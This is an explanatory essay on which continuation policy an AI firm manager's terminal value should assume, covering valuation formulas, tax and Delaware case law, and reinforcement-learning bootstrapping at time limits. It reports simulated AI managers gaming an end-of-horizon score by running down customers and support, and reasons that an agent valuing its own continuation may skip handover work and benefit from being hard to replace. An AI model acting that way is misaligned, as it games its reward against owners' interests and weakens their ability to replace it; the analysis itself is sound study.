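# Who is assumed to run the firm after the horizon in an AI manager's terminal value

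## What a terminal value is, and why it needs an assumption about who runs the firm

In corporate finance, a firm's terminal value is an estimate of what the firm will be worth at some future date. Analysts need one because a firm can keep earning indefinitely, but they can forecast its cash flows in detail only for a limited period. *Closure in Valuation*, by the finance professor Damodaran, describes the usual procedure, which is to forecast cash flows year by year for that period and then put a single figure on everything that comes later. That figure is often most of the firm's estimated value. In Damodaran's September 2019 valuation of the brewer Heineken, ten years of forecast cash flows had a present value of 15.3 billion euros and the terminal value 36.4 billion, or 70 percent of the total. *Income Approach* (Schnyder, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the share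 can reach around 80 percent.

An AI agent that manages a firm needs the same figure if its owner rewards it for profit over a limited period. What the firm is worth at the end of that period depends on who runs it afterwards. That could be the agent itself, a typical human manager, or nobody, if the owner closes the firm and sells its assets. These assumptions can give very different values for the same firm on the same day, and an agent that tries to maximise the value will act differently under each of them. Few authors have addressed this choice directly for AI managers. Most of what we can say about it is inferred from corporate finance, valuation law and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards), with some evidence from simulations in which language models run businesses.

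### The agent's objective

Call the date at which the agent's directly measured profits stop counting the horizon, T. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later money counts for less than earlier money. The agent then maximises the expected value of

profit_1 / (1 + r) + profit_2 / (1 + r)^2 + … + profit_T / (1 + r)^T + TV_T / (1 + r)^T

The owner can read every profit in this sum off the accounts, but no record available at date T contains the terminal value, TV_T, because it concerns later years.

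Setting T further away shrinks the last term, but only slowly at the discount rates firms use. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025), a theoretical work on reinforcement learning, shows that ignoring all rewards after the first H periods loses at most γ^H times V_max, where γ is the discount factor (here 1 / (1 + r)) and V_max is the most that the whole endless sequence of rewards could be worth. If a firm earns the same profit every year for ever, discounted at 10 percent, 62 percent of its value lies beyond year 5 and 39 percent beyond year 10. The horizon would have to be 49 years away for the remainder to fall below 1 percent, which is longer than most owners will wait to assess a manager.

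### What goes wrong without a terminal value

If the owner leaves out the terminal value, the agent ignores all receipts after T. Suppose an outlay of 1 million brings in 0.3 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those receipts are worth 1.84 million, so a manager who counts all ten years makes the investment. With five years left before T, the receipts the agent counts are worth 1.14 million, and it still invests. With four years left, they are worth 0.95 million, and it refuses. Research, maintenance and customer care also cost money now and bring returns over later years. As T approaches, the agent drops such spending, starting with whatever pays back most slowly.

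Operations researchers call distortions of this sort end effects. Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising for the long game*, review them in models that plan national energy systems over several decades. These models count the full construction cost of a wind farm built in a late year but only a few years of its earnings, so they favour gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run. Modellers often respond by crediting each plant with a salvage value for its unused life, which is a simple terminal value. In the few studies that have checked, this reduced end effects but did not eliminate them. In the version Ruiz Manuel and colleagues describe, the credit depends on the plant's cost and remaining life and includes no estimate of what anyone will earn from it.

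A similar pattern appears when language models run simulated firms. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models managed a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days and were graded only on their final cash. Business simulations differ in what they count at the close, as *Factory-simulator* (2026) notes. In its best run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wound its customer base down to zero by day 420 and finished with 11.3 million dollars, the second-highest result of any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 12.6 million and kept customers into the final week. But its planning file from day 469 cuts weekly operations spending, which pays for reliability and customer support, from 35,000 dollars to 7,000 over the last five weeks. The firm had about 7,000 subscribers at the start of that plan, and the grading rule counted only what they would pay before the end.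 *CEO-Bench* did not include a version with a terminal value, so competition or mismanagement may explain part of the decline. Sol's run is still a fairly clear case of a firm that scored well but had no business left to continue after the simulation.

The evidence on human executives is more mixed. The magazine strategy+business reports a study of chief executives on fixed-term contracts, in which investment fell 8 percent in the second-to-last year and another 9 percent in the last. In a Frankfurt School blog post about their own study, researchers report that investment fell sharply when firms let executives' stock options vest early, which shortens the period that their pay depends on. It is less certain whether executives also cut research before they retire. *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) found that they do. But *Does Executive Compensation Affect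 Investment?* (1992) reports that spending on research and advertising tends to be largest in a chief executive's last years, a result it describes as surprising. *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs* (Cazier, 2011) attributes much of the disagreement to how the studies were designed.

Some executives say they put off maintenance to meet a nearer deadline, the next earnings report. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 78 percent admitted to giving up long-term value for smoother earnings. According to Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, 55 percent of the firms would delay a project to avoid missing a target, and some reported deferring maintenance or hiring.

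*Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives* (2012) reports that the cuts in research are smaller when the chief executive owns shares. A share is a claim on profits after the executive has left, so owning shares gives the executive a kind of terminal value. This suggests why people might behave better than the truncated sum predicts. An AI agent with a purely truncated objective has no terminal value, and it may have no reputation or next job to protect either.

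### Two formulas and the forecast inside them

Two formulas are common for a firm that will keep operating, which valuers call a going concern. The perpetual growth formula treats cash flow after T as growing at a constant rate g for ever:

TV_T = (cash flow in year T+1) / (r − g)

The alternative is a market multiple. The analyst takes a measure of the firm's size at the horizon, such as revenue or operating earnings, and multiplies it by the ratio of similar firms' market value to the same measure. A textbook chapter also titled *Closure in Valuation* gives the example of a firm with expected revenues of 6 billion dollars and a multiple of 2, which gives a terminal value of 12 billion dollars.

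Damodaran (2005), in *The Value of Control*, valued the video-rental chain Blockbuster after the investor Carl Icahn had challenged its management and won seats on the board. If the existing managers' practices continued, Damodaran expected a cash flow of 102 million dollars in the first year after a five-year forecast. With a discount rate of 6.76 percent and perpetual growth of 3 percent, the terminal value is 102 / (0.0676 − 0.03), or about 2,714 million. Damodaran then valued a better-run Blockbuster that earned 6.20 percent on its existing capital instead of 4.06 percent, keeping the discount and growth rates the same. The cash flow rose to 156 million and the terminal value to 4,145 million, 53 percent more.

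The shops, the customers and the economy are the same in both calculations. The better managers are hypothetical, so the second figure doesn't predict what Icahn's people would have achieved, but it shows how much of a terminal value can depend on an assumption about management. For comparison, when Schnyder and colleagues cut the discount rate from 10 to 9 percent in their own example, the valuation rose 14 percent, from 50.4 to 57.3 million dollars. Valuers argue at length about changes of that size. Damodaran writes that anyone who values a business makes assumptions about "both who will run that business and how they will run it".

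The growth rate also depends on the manager. In the long run, it equals the share of operating income the firm reinvests multiplied by the return on that investment. The manager chooses how much to reinvest and strongly affects the return.

The forecast is harder to see in a multiple. Buyers pay twice revenue for a firm because of the cash they expect to take out of it later. If the perpetual growth formula holds, the right multiple of next year's earnings is the fraction of earnings that turns into cash, divided by r − g. If half of earnings turn into cash, r is 10 percent and g is 2 percent, the multiple is 6.25. An analyst who copies a multiple from comparable firms therefore also copies whatever investors expect of the people who run those firms. In *Terminal Value*, Damodaran objects on related grounds and calls the results "Trojan Horse DCFs" because the most important number in these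 discounted cash flow valuations is really a market price.

### Continuation policies

Reinforcement learning has a precise vocabulary for the assumption about management. A policy is a rule that fixes what a decision-maker does in each situation, or formally a function from states to actions. The state of a firm at T includes its cash, equipment, staff, contracts and reputation. Write s for that state and π for a policy. The value of the firm at the horizon is then

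V^π(s) = expected value of profit_(T+1) / (1 + r) + profit_(T+2) / (1 + r)^2 + …

where π makes every decision after T. Without π the right-hand side has no definite value, since later profits depend on later decisions. The policy that a terminal value assumes will govern the firm after the horizon is its continuation policy, and every terminal value has one, whether or not the person who calculated it had one in mind.

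*A probabilistic numerical method for optimal multiple switching problem* (2012), for example, treats investment in power plants as a series of switches between states of the system. To make an infinite-horizon problem finite, it counts gains and switching costs up to T, then adds a final value equal to the expected gain after T if no further switch takes place. This assumes a continuation policy of leaving everything as it stands, which no real manager would follow for ever. The final value also still has to be calculated over an infinite period, so in practice the method replaces it with a more convenient one, within set mathematical limits.

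For a firm under an AI agent, three continuation policies are the obvious candidates.

- Agent value, V_A, is the firm's terminal value if the agent keeps managing it. The agent will usually have to estimate this itself, and to use such an estimate in place of rewards not yet observed is what reinforcement learning calls bootstrapping.
- Successor value, V_H, is the terminal value if a typical human manager takes over. "Typical" matters here. Damodaran's better-run Blockbuster has an optimal team, which is a more generous assumption.
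- Liquidation value, V_L, is what is left if the firm stops trading, sells its assets and pays its debts.

V_A and V_H both treat the firm as a going concern. The replacement gap, V_A minus V_H, is the value lost when the agent leaves. All of these quantities depend on the state s, which the agent shapes throughout the period before T. The choice of continuation policy therefore affects what the agent does long before anyone takes over.

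### An example with three projects

Suppose an agent has 10 million to invest before T. It can put all of it into Project A (a system that only the agent can operate), put all of it into Project B (a documented process and a brand), or hold the cash. Neither project earns anything before T, so the options differ only in their terminal values. Those values all fall on the same date, so discounting does not change their ranking.

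| Use of the 10 million | V_A: the agent stays | V_H: a human takes over | V_L: the firm closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A: system only the agent can operate | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Project B: documented process and brand | 18 | 16 | 3 |
| Hold cash | 10 | 10 | 10 |

*Value at the horizon, in millions.*

An agent whose terminal value is V_A chooses Project A, which turns 10 million into 30 million. Under V_H, Project A turns 10 million into 2 million, so the agent chooses Project B, which is worth 16 million. Under V_L, both projects lose money and the agent keeps the cash. An agent with no terminal value would also keep the cash, provided that cash in the bank counts as profit, but V_L does assign some value to a brand that another firm might buy.

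The replacement gap is 28 million for Project A, 2 million for Project B and zero for cash, so a wrong assumption about who will run the firm can be expensive in either direction. If the agent builds Project A based on V_A and the owner then hands the firm to a human, the owner has 2 million instead of the 16 million Project B would have left. If the agent chooses Project B based on V_H and then stays, the firm has 18 million instead of the 30 million it could have had. Assuming liquidation and holding the cash costs the firm 20 million if the agent stays, 6 million if a human takes over, and nothing if the owner closes the business.

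## The case for assuming that the agent keeps managing

Owners often choose a horizon for reasons unrelated to how long the firm will last, such as a bonus date, a contract renewal or the end of the financial year. If the owner intends to keep the agent in charge afterward, the horizon only marks where the accounting stops, and V_A is the terminal value that restores what the accounting leaves out. The argument takes a little algebra, and reinforcement learning researchers have tested a version of it in simulations.

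### Why V_A restores the full objective

An owner who plans to keep both the firm and the agent wants the largest discounted sum of profits with no end date:

profit_1 / (1 + r) + profit_2 / (1 + r)^2 + profit_3 / (1 + r)^3 + …

We can split this sum at T. The terms up to T are the profits that the agent's objective includes. Every later term contains the factor 1 / (1 + r)^T, and factoring it out leaves a sum whose expected value is V^π(s), the firm's value at the horizon. If the agent makes the decisions after T, this value is V_A by definition. The truncated objective with V_A as its terminal value therefore equals the untruncated objective, so both rank any two plans in the same order.

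With four years left, the agent refused the earlier outlay of 1 million because it counted only 0.95 million of the receipts. V_A adds the receipts from the six later years, worth 0.89 million today, which brings the total back to 1.84 million. Moving T changes how the 1.84 million is divided between the receipts before T and V_A, but not the total, so the agent invests whether the horizon is four years or four months away.

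Suppose one plan leaves the firm in state x and another leaves it in state y. A terminal value ranks the two plans correctly for every possible pattern of earlier profits only if the difference between its values for x and y is the same as under V_A. It can therefore differ from V_A only by a fixed sum, which adds the same amount to every plan. So V_H would work as well as V_A if the replacement gap were the same in every state the agent could bring about. In the example with three projects, the gap is 28 million, 2 million or zero, and using V_H instead of V_A moves Project A from first place to last.

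Control engineers use the same algebra. In model predictive control, a controller plans a few steps ahead, adds an estimate for everything after that, takes the first step and then plans again. The idea goes back to the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A manager with a rolling five-year plan does much the same and never reaches the end of the plan.

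Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, state the result for a controller that minimises cost. If the terminal term is the true cost of driving optimally for ever after, the truncated problem has the same solution as the endless one, even with a single-step horizon. They require the same discount factor before and after the horizon, and their exact result does not cover limits, such as safety rules, that still apply beyond it. A firm can easily break the discounting condition. If the owner discounts the agent's profits at 10 percent but a valuer calculates the terminal value at 8 percent, a level profit after T counts for 12.5 times its yearly amount instead of 10, and the agent will postpone too much profit beyond the horizon.

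Hamze and colleagues had to estimate the terminal cost with a reinforcement learning model. In simulated motorway traffic, a truck that used this estimate had no collisions and the lowest cost of any version they tried, including one with a terminal cost of zero. It planned only three steps ahead. This supports improving the terminal value before lengthening the horizon, although a firm can behave unexpectedly in far more ways than a truck can.

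### How reinforcement learning treats a time limit

Reinforcement learning agents usually train in episodes. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, then the simulation resets and the agent starts again from somewhere else. Many tasks have no natural end, and the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) worked out what the agent should assume happens after such a limit and named their answer partial-episode bootstrapping.

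They begin from the return, the discounted sum of an agent's future rewards. Let G_(t:T) be the part of the return that arrives between step t and the time limit T, and let S_T be the state at the limit. The value of a state s at step t is then

v_π(s) = expected value of G_(t:T) + γ^(T−t) × v_π(S_T)

This is the same split as before, with rewards in place of profits. The same policy π appears on both sides, so the value of the last state is its value under the agent's own policy.

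The agent doesn't know v_π and has to learn an estimate of it. After each step it moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards a target. In the middle of an episode, the target is

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

With or without partial-episode bootstrapping, the target is the reward alone when the task itself has ended, for example because a robot has fallen over. The two methods differ only at the time limit, where an agent using bootstrapping still adds the discounted estimated value of the next state, as it would at any other step, while an agent without it uses the reward alone, as if the task had ended.

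Suppose a firm earns 2 million in the last year before T and the agent estimates its value at T as 30 million. With γ at 1 / 1.1, the target is 2 + 27.3 = 29.3 million if the agent bootstraps at T and 2 million if it doesn't. An agent that doesn't bootstrap sometimes reaches the same state halfway through an episode and sometimes at the limit, so its estimate for that state ends up near the average of two incompatible targets. The error spreads to earlier states because the agent uses that estimate in their targets.

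Pardo and colleagues show the effect in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and an episode lasts at most three steps. A standard agent learned to head for the nearest reward even when it could not reach it in time. An agent that could see the remaining time went for the nearest reward if it was within reach and otherwise stayed where it was. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited, although it had trained only on episodes of at most three steps.

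Pardo and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated robots. One robot, Hopper, has a single leg and earns reward by moving forward. When the agent could see a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The researchers call this a "photo finish". It resembles GPT-5.6 Sol's run in *CEO-Bench*, which ended with no customers. An agent trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

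In another task, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one. Bootstrapping also helped agents that learn from stored experience. In a grid with a limit of 200 steps, storing more experience made the standard agent much worse but made almost no difference to the agent that bootstrapped at the limit.

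These results are strong for tasks that do continue. For tasks with a genuine deadline, Pardo and colleagues instead recommend showing the agent the remaining time and giving it no credit for anything later. Their method therefore depends on the owner's intentions, which the agent cannot work out from the time limit alone. It also needs reliable predictions, and they suggest starting episodes from many different states so that the agent learns about the states it will have to value. An agent that manages a real firm gets only one run and may reach T in a state it has never seen.

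### Standard practice by 2026

Bootstrapping at time limits was still something of a trick when Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) discussed it as the "infinite bootstrap" in *Learning to Locomote*. By 2026, researchers were mentioning it in appendices. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) stop bootstrapping when a task truly ends but allow it at time limits, which they call "standard off-policy practice" (off-policy methods learn from stored experience).

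The distinction also appears in ordinary software. In *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library that speeds up these calculations, an episode that ended naturally gets a future value of zero, while the user must supply a continuation value for one that was cut short. The library cannot check whose policy that value assumes. The owner of a firm who writes a terminal value into an agent's objective faces the same choice, with no software to prompt it.

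The closest case to an AI manager is the language-model agent that Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) built for long research projects in *Learning What to Investigate Next*. The agent decides which experiment to run next and passes the work to a second agent. A project is too long for the model's working memory, so the system clears that memory between decisions, and the training software may cut the record of a project into several pieces. The paper's rule is that "only true environment termination may stop value bootstrapping; infrastructure boundaries never do". Under this rule, an annual review of an agent that stays in its job is an infrastructure boundary. But the system treats the end of the research budget as a true end, so someone still has to decide which limits count as true ends.

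*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) studies robots that handle objects and measures what happens when an agent ignores the future after a cut. It uses the term "truncation bias" for the undervaluing of attempts that ran out of time. Its method, which bootstraps, had the best results on the measure of success and the worst on the measure of failure, and the paper attributes both to the bootstrapping. An owner might similarly expect V_A to include profits that are on their way, but also to drop more slowly when a firm is about to fail.

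One alternative is to run longer episodes. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) extended episodes until the discounted rewards beyond the end were negligible, which reduced the training steps needed by 10.4 percent across their simulated robot tasks. Extra steps are easy to run in a simulation, but for a firm with level profits and a 10 percent discount rate, the same remedy would require the 49-year horizon calculated earlier.

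*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which describes a language-model agent that learns to operate phone apps, reports a result that points the other way. When a system crash cut an attempt short, assuming a future value of zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate than using the agent's learned estimate. The paper concludes that a predictable pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable estimate. This is a serious warning about V_A, because the agent's estimate of its own future can be badly wrong or inflated. But assuming zero loses little in a phone task, which is worth at most 1 and is over within minutes. For a firm, the same assumption can remove most of its value and bring back the neglected maintenance that a terminal value is supposed to prevent.

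### Which version of the agent?

"The agent keeps managing" can mean that its present policy continues unchanged, that the owner keeps training it, or that it manages as well as possible. Suppose a firm earns 10 million a year under the agent's present policy, with no growth and a discount rate of 10 percent. Further training would raise earnings to 12 million a year from the fourth year after T, and a perfect manager would earn 15 million a year from the start.

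| Policy after the horizon | Yearly profit after T | V_A |
|---|---|---|
| Present policy, frozen | 10 | 100 |
| Policy after more training | 10 for three years, then 12 | 115 |
| Best possible policy | 15 | 150 |

*In millions.*

In the formula from Pardo and colleagues, v_π refers to the frozen policy. This version is the easiest to check, because the owner can compare the forecast with the agent's record. It can be useful even for an agent that is still learning, though it may look too cautious there, because planning on the basis of a mediocre policy can still give good results. Msaad and McAllister (2026) show this in *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients*. Their controller predicts where an existing policy would lead and penalizes plans that end far from that point. They prove that the controller's long-run cost exceeds the existing policy's by at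 most a fixed error. The designer can set that error to zero, but this leaves the controller less room to improve on the policy. The proof assumes that the controller predicts its system exactly, which no manager of a firm can do.

A terminal value that assumes a frozen policy leaves out any benefit that only a better version of the agent could produce. Suppose the agent can spend 10 million to collect customer data. The data is worth 8 million under the present policy, 14 million under the policy after more training, and 25 million under a perfect manager. An agent that assumes its policy is frozen rejects the project. If its owner then keeps training it, the firm misses a net gain of 4 million.

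Some systems already learn while they work. In the research system of Samanta and colleagues, an agent can switch to newly trained parameters partway through a project, so several versions of a model may work on it in turn. The system learns from the returns of the whole project, which reflect the later versions' decisions too. These returns give a value for the agent as it actually develops, but only after the fact. A terminal value has to forecast the improvement, and training does not always improve an agent. When Samanta and colleagues trained a separate agent for each type of task, the number of problems solved rose from 50 to 60 out of 100 for equation finding but fell from 76 to 48 on a set of causal-discovery problems.

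Assuming the best possible policy gives the cleanest mathematics, and Hamze and colleagues do so in their exact result. But this gives only an upper limit on what a real agent would achieve. Samanta and colleagues deliberately avoid the assumption and define value as what the continuing policy is expected to achieve, rather than the most that anyone could achieve. An agent that used the upper limit would buy the customer data because a perfect manager could make 25 million from it, even though the agent itself would make only 8 million.

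The equivalence with the untruncated objective therefore holds only if the policy in V_A is the one that will run the firm. That is the frozen policy if the owner leaves the agent alone, or the trained policy if the owner keeps training it, with a realistic allowance for training that fails. A firm should use the best possible policy in V_A only if it has reason to think its agent is close to perfect.

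### The value in Project A

Project A, the system that only the agent can operate, shows what an owner gives up by using another terminal value. The system might reset thousands of prices every hour, which no human team could supervise in the same way. Suppose its value of 30 million under V_A comes from saving 3 million a year forever, discounted at 10 percent.

The owner receives those savings in cash every year, and within five years of the horizon they are worth 11.4 million, more than the 10 million that the project cost. The same system is worth 2 million under V_H and nothing under V_L. Both values are calculated as if the savings stop at T, but the savings continue if the agent is still there, so neither value is a cautious estimate of them.

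A system that only one manager can run becomes a problem for the owner only when that manager leaves. Owners presumably hire an AI agent partly because it can do things that a human manager can't. An agent that values its investments under V_H will favour projects that a human could also run, so the owner pays for those abilities while discouraging the agent from building anything that depends on them.

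### If the agent leaves

The obvious objection is that an owner may retire the agent, return to human management or install a newer model. In any of these cases, V_A is based on a future that will not happen.

Reinforcement learning helps less here than it seems to, because its methods cover only two cases: a task that ends, where the future value is zero, and a task that continues under the same policy, where the agent bootstraps. When an owner dismisses an agent, the firm continues under a different policy, so it would be a mistake to use either zero or the agent's own value. The experiments of Pardo and colleagues support V_A only where the agent stays.

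Replacement by a newer model is probably the most common case, since models change quickly. Samanta and colleagues used two generations of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in one paper. A newer model is a very different successor from a human. If it can run the pricing system as well as the old one did, the savings continue and V_A is about right, or even too low. Whether it can depends on how the old agent built the system. A newer model can easily take over documented software, but it may get little from a system that relies on the old model's particular habits. An owner who expects regular upgrades can read V_A as the value under whichever models will hold the job. This reading extends the idea of a policy that improves with training.

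This reply does not work for a human successor. If the owner knows that a human will take over at T, the horizon marks a change of manager as well as an accounting cutoff, so the argument for V_A does not apply. If the owner is unsure, V_A is too high by the replacement gap multiplied by the chance of a handover to a human.

V_A also gives the agent no reason to prepare for its own departure. Suppose spending 0.5 million on manuals and on training a human deputy would raise V_H by 5 million and leave V_A unchanged. An agent that maximises V_A would not spend the money. It may even gain from being hard to replace, if that makes the owner less likely to dismiss it.

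A partial answer is that a language-model agent often has to hand over its work to another copy of itself. In the system that Samanta and colleagues built, each experiment goes to a new agent with no memory of earlier ones. Before finishing, the agent saves a handover note with its evidence and open questions, and later agents work from the stored record. An AI manager with limited memory would need similar notes to run a firm for years, so good records raise V_A too. However, the system's designers built the notes into its procedure, so it does not show that an agent would write them because of its terminal value. Notes good enough for another copy of the same model may also leave out much of what a human would need, such as the reasons behind a supplier contract or whom to call when a delivery fails.

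The owner can also ask for a handover as a duty separate from the terminal value, much as firms require their managers to keep proper accounts. The result is hard to check, since a manual that nobody has used may turn out to be useless. An owner could test it by having a human run one branch from the manual for a week.

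## The case for assuming that a typical human manager takes over

An agent with V_H as its terminal value has a reason to prepare a handover even without a separate instruction. In the earlier example, manuals and a trained deputy cost 0.5 million and raised V_H by 5 million. If the horizon is five years away and the discount rate is 10 percent, that increase is worth 3.1 million today, so the agent spends the money.

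The broader argument is that an owner owns the firm but usually not the agent that manages it. The owner probably rents the agent from its developer, which can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. The owner can sell the firm, leave it to heirs or use it as security for a loan, and whoever ends up with it will choose its manager. A brand, a lease and a trained workforce remain when the agent goes, and V_H is an estimate of what they are worth under a competent manager.

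V_H also limits the loss if the owner guesses wrong about who will be in charge. In the example with three projects, V_H favours Project B, while V_A favours Project A. An owner who thinks the agent is as likely to leave as to stay does slightly better on average with Project B (17 million against 16 million) and avoids the risk of ending up with only 2 million.

### The buyer in a valuation

Tax authorities need a value for family firms whose shares never trade, and they get one by imagining a sale. *Revenue Ruling 59-60* (1959), the IRS's guidance on such shares, defines fair market value as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, with neither forced to deal and both reasonably informed. In the US Tax Court's *Furman v. Commissioner* (1998), the judge adds that these are hypothetical people whose traits need not match those of the real parties, and that both seek the greatest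 economic advantage. An informed stranger pays for the profits she expects to obtain herself, with managers she can keep or hire. The present manager's contribution therefore counts toward the price only if the buyer can rely on it, though the definition doesn't assume that the manager leaves.

International accounting rules similarly take the view of a hypothetical outsider. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement*, fair value is the price that market participants would pay in an orderly sale on the measurement date. The firm's intention to keep an asset is irrelevant. The firm doesn't have to name likely buyers, but it must identify their general characteristics. According to the International Accounting Standards Board's *Market participants*, buyers and sellers must be knowledgeable and independent of each other.

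The standard has no rule on AI managers, but it has a related one. When a firm estimates fair value from its own data, it must adjust the data for any advantage that other market participants could not obtain, such as an "entity-specific synergy". Suppose an agent's pricing system saves 3 million a year and no buyer could operate it. By inference, a valuer would have to leave those savings out, as V_H does, but would keep them if any buyer could license the same agent. The standard covers only financial reports, and an owner is free to reward a manager on some other basis.

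### Replacing the manager on paper

The IRS warns in its ruling that a "one-man" business may lose value when it loses its manager, especially if nobody in the firm is trained to take over. Appraisers weigh this against anything that offsets it, such as life insurance or the possibility of hiring competent management for the same pay. This is close to calculating V_H, which means replacing the present manager with a competent one and charging the firm for the replacement.

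Earnings also need correcting for pay, because people who control a small firm can take its profits as salaries and bonuses, which makes the firm look less profitable than it is. The ruling therefore calls for a detailed list of officers' salaries if they seem excessive. Valuers commonly go further than the ruling prescribes and substitute a market salary.

For an AI manager, the correction probably goes in the opposite direction. Suppose a firm earns 3 million a year after paying 0.2 million for its agent, and a human team would get the same results for 0.8 million. Profit under the humans would be 2.4 million. With no growth and a 10 percent discount rate, the firm is worth 30 million if the agent stays (V_A) and 24 million if humans take over (V_H). The replacement gap of 6 million comes entirely from the human team's higher cost.

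A key-person discount is a reduction in a firm's valuation because it depends on one person. *Furman* concerned a family company that ran Burger King restaurants in Florida. The founders' son, Robert Furman, chose the sites, supervised construction and was friends with the founders of the chain. The company had no succession plan and no employee who could replace him. The US Tax Court accepted that the company could hire a professional manager, but found that a buyer would still face a period without management and the risk of paying the new manager more for worse results. It reduced the value of the shares by 10 percent for dependence on Furman, on top of a 40 percent discount because the shares gave no control and were hard to sell.

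Those risks make a good checklist for V_H, but Furman was still running the company on both valuation dates, so the 10 percent discount covered the possibility that he might die, become disabled or resign. It did not estimate what the company would have lost without him. A 20 percent chance of losing half the firm's value would justify the same discount. An appraiser who knows that the manager is leaving should deduct more. *Estate of Feldmar v. Commissioner* is closer to that situation because the owner had already died. According to the law-firm network Primerus, the valuation included a key-person discount because the business relied heavily on the owner's specialised marketing techniques.

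### Goodwill that leaves with the manager

In the IRS's ruling, goodwill rests on earnings above a fair return on the firm's tangible assets. Valuers often divide goodwill into enterprise goodwill, which belongs to the firm and passes to a buyer with the shares, and personal goodwill, which comes from one individual's skill, reputation or contacts and may disappear when that person leaves. The ruling doesn't make this division, but the factors it lists as supporting goodwill (the prestige of the business, a brand name, a long record of success in one place) are mostly things a buyer could keep.

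Goodwill can be split the same way when the manager is an AI agent. Suppose a firm has tangible assets of 20 million and a fair return on them is 8 percent, or 1.6 million a year. The firm earns 4.6 million under the agent and would earn 2.6 million under a human, so its excess earnings are 3 million under the agent and 1 million under a human. Capitalised at 10 percent, these give goodwill of 30 million and 10 million. The 10 million is enterprise goodwill, and the other 20 million is the agent's equivalent of personal goodwill, which equals the replacement gap.

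A manager can turn personal advantages into assets that the firm owns. In 1976, Furman's company paid 500,000 dollars for three restaurants and exclusive rights to open more in three counties, allocating 200,000 dollars of the price to those rights. The US Tax Court found that Furman's contacts had made the purchase possible. His personal friendships had therefore helped the company acquire territorial rights of its own, although the court didn't classify the friendships and rights in this way. V_H would similarly reward an agent for converting its own abilities into contracts, records and procedures that a successor can use.

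### Kamerman's Technicolor or Perelman's

A long lawsuit over the film-processing company Technicolor depended on whose management a valuer should assume. Technicolor's chief executive, Morton Kamerman, planned to open about 1,000 one-hour film-developing shops for about 150 million dollars. By August 1982 the company had opened 21 of a planned 50, and it expected the one-hour business to lose 5.2 million dollars in the financial year to June 1983. That November a company controlled by the investor Ronald Perelman bought most of Technicolor for 23 dollars a share. Perelman intended to sell the one-hour shops and three other divisions. In January 1983 a merger forced out the remaining shareholders at the same price. One of them, Cinerama, asked the courts to appraise its 201,200 shares.

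The first judge valued them at $21.60 each, as if Kamerman's plan had continued. He reasoned that a departing shareholder is entitled to part of the firm under its existing plan and management, but not to value that an acquirer's new managers create. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cede & Co. v. Technicolor, Inc.* (1996). Perelman already controlled Technicolor by the date of the merger and had begun to carry out his own plan, so the judge should have valued the firm under that plan. The law excluded only speculative effects of the merger.

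The share values that followed are surprisingly close. In *Cede & Co. v. Technicolor, Inc* (2003), after a new trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery calculated a corrected value of $21.98 under Perelman's plan. In *Cede & Co. v. Technicolor, Inc* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court raised this to $28.41.

| Valuation | Plan assumed | Dollars per share |
|---|---|---|
| Cinerama's expert, first trial | Perelman's | 62.75 |
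| Technicolor's expert, first trial | Kamerman's | 13.14 |
| First judge, 1990 | Kamerman's | 21.60 |
| Delaware Court of Chancery, as corrected in 2004 | Perelman's | 21.98 |
| Delaware Supreme Court, 2005 | Perelman's | 28.41 |

The experts disagreed about much besides management, so the difference between 13.14 and 62.75 dollars does not measure management's effect. The second trial judge wrote that Perelman's plan played no large part in the result. Perelman left the divisions he kept as they were, so the plan added only the cash from selling the others. The two sides' estimates of that cash differed by 65 cents a share. The first judge had put the whole difference between the plans at 4.43 dollars, a figure the Supreme Court refused to make binding. The final rise to 28.41 dollars came from a lower discount rate (15.28 percent instead of 19.89) and a lower figure for debt.

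The case supports V_H only under certain conditions. The court chose the plan in force on the valuation date, not the old manager's plan or a typical manager's. If a human has already taken charge by the horizon, the same rule gives that human's value. If the agent is still running the firm and no replacement has been arranged, it gives V_A. Matthews (2006), in *A Review of Valuations in Delaware Appraisal Cases, 2004–2005*, adds that Delaware courts normally ignore plans an outside acquirer makes before it gains control, but should count such plans in mergers where control has already changed hands. By analogy, an owner's vague intention to hire a human would not be enough to support V_H.

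### The rollout guarantee

Dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions made in stages, provides a different argument for V_H, one that holds even if no human ever takes over. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas describes a method called rollout, which starts from an existing policy (the base policy) and works out what each state would be worth if that policy made every later decision. As in model predictive control, the planner then uses this value as the estimate at the end of each plan. The resulting behaviour is the rollout policy.

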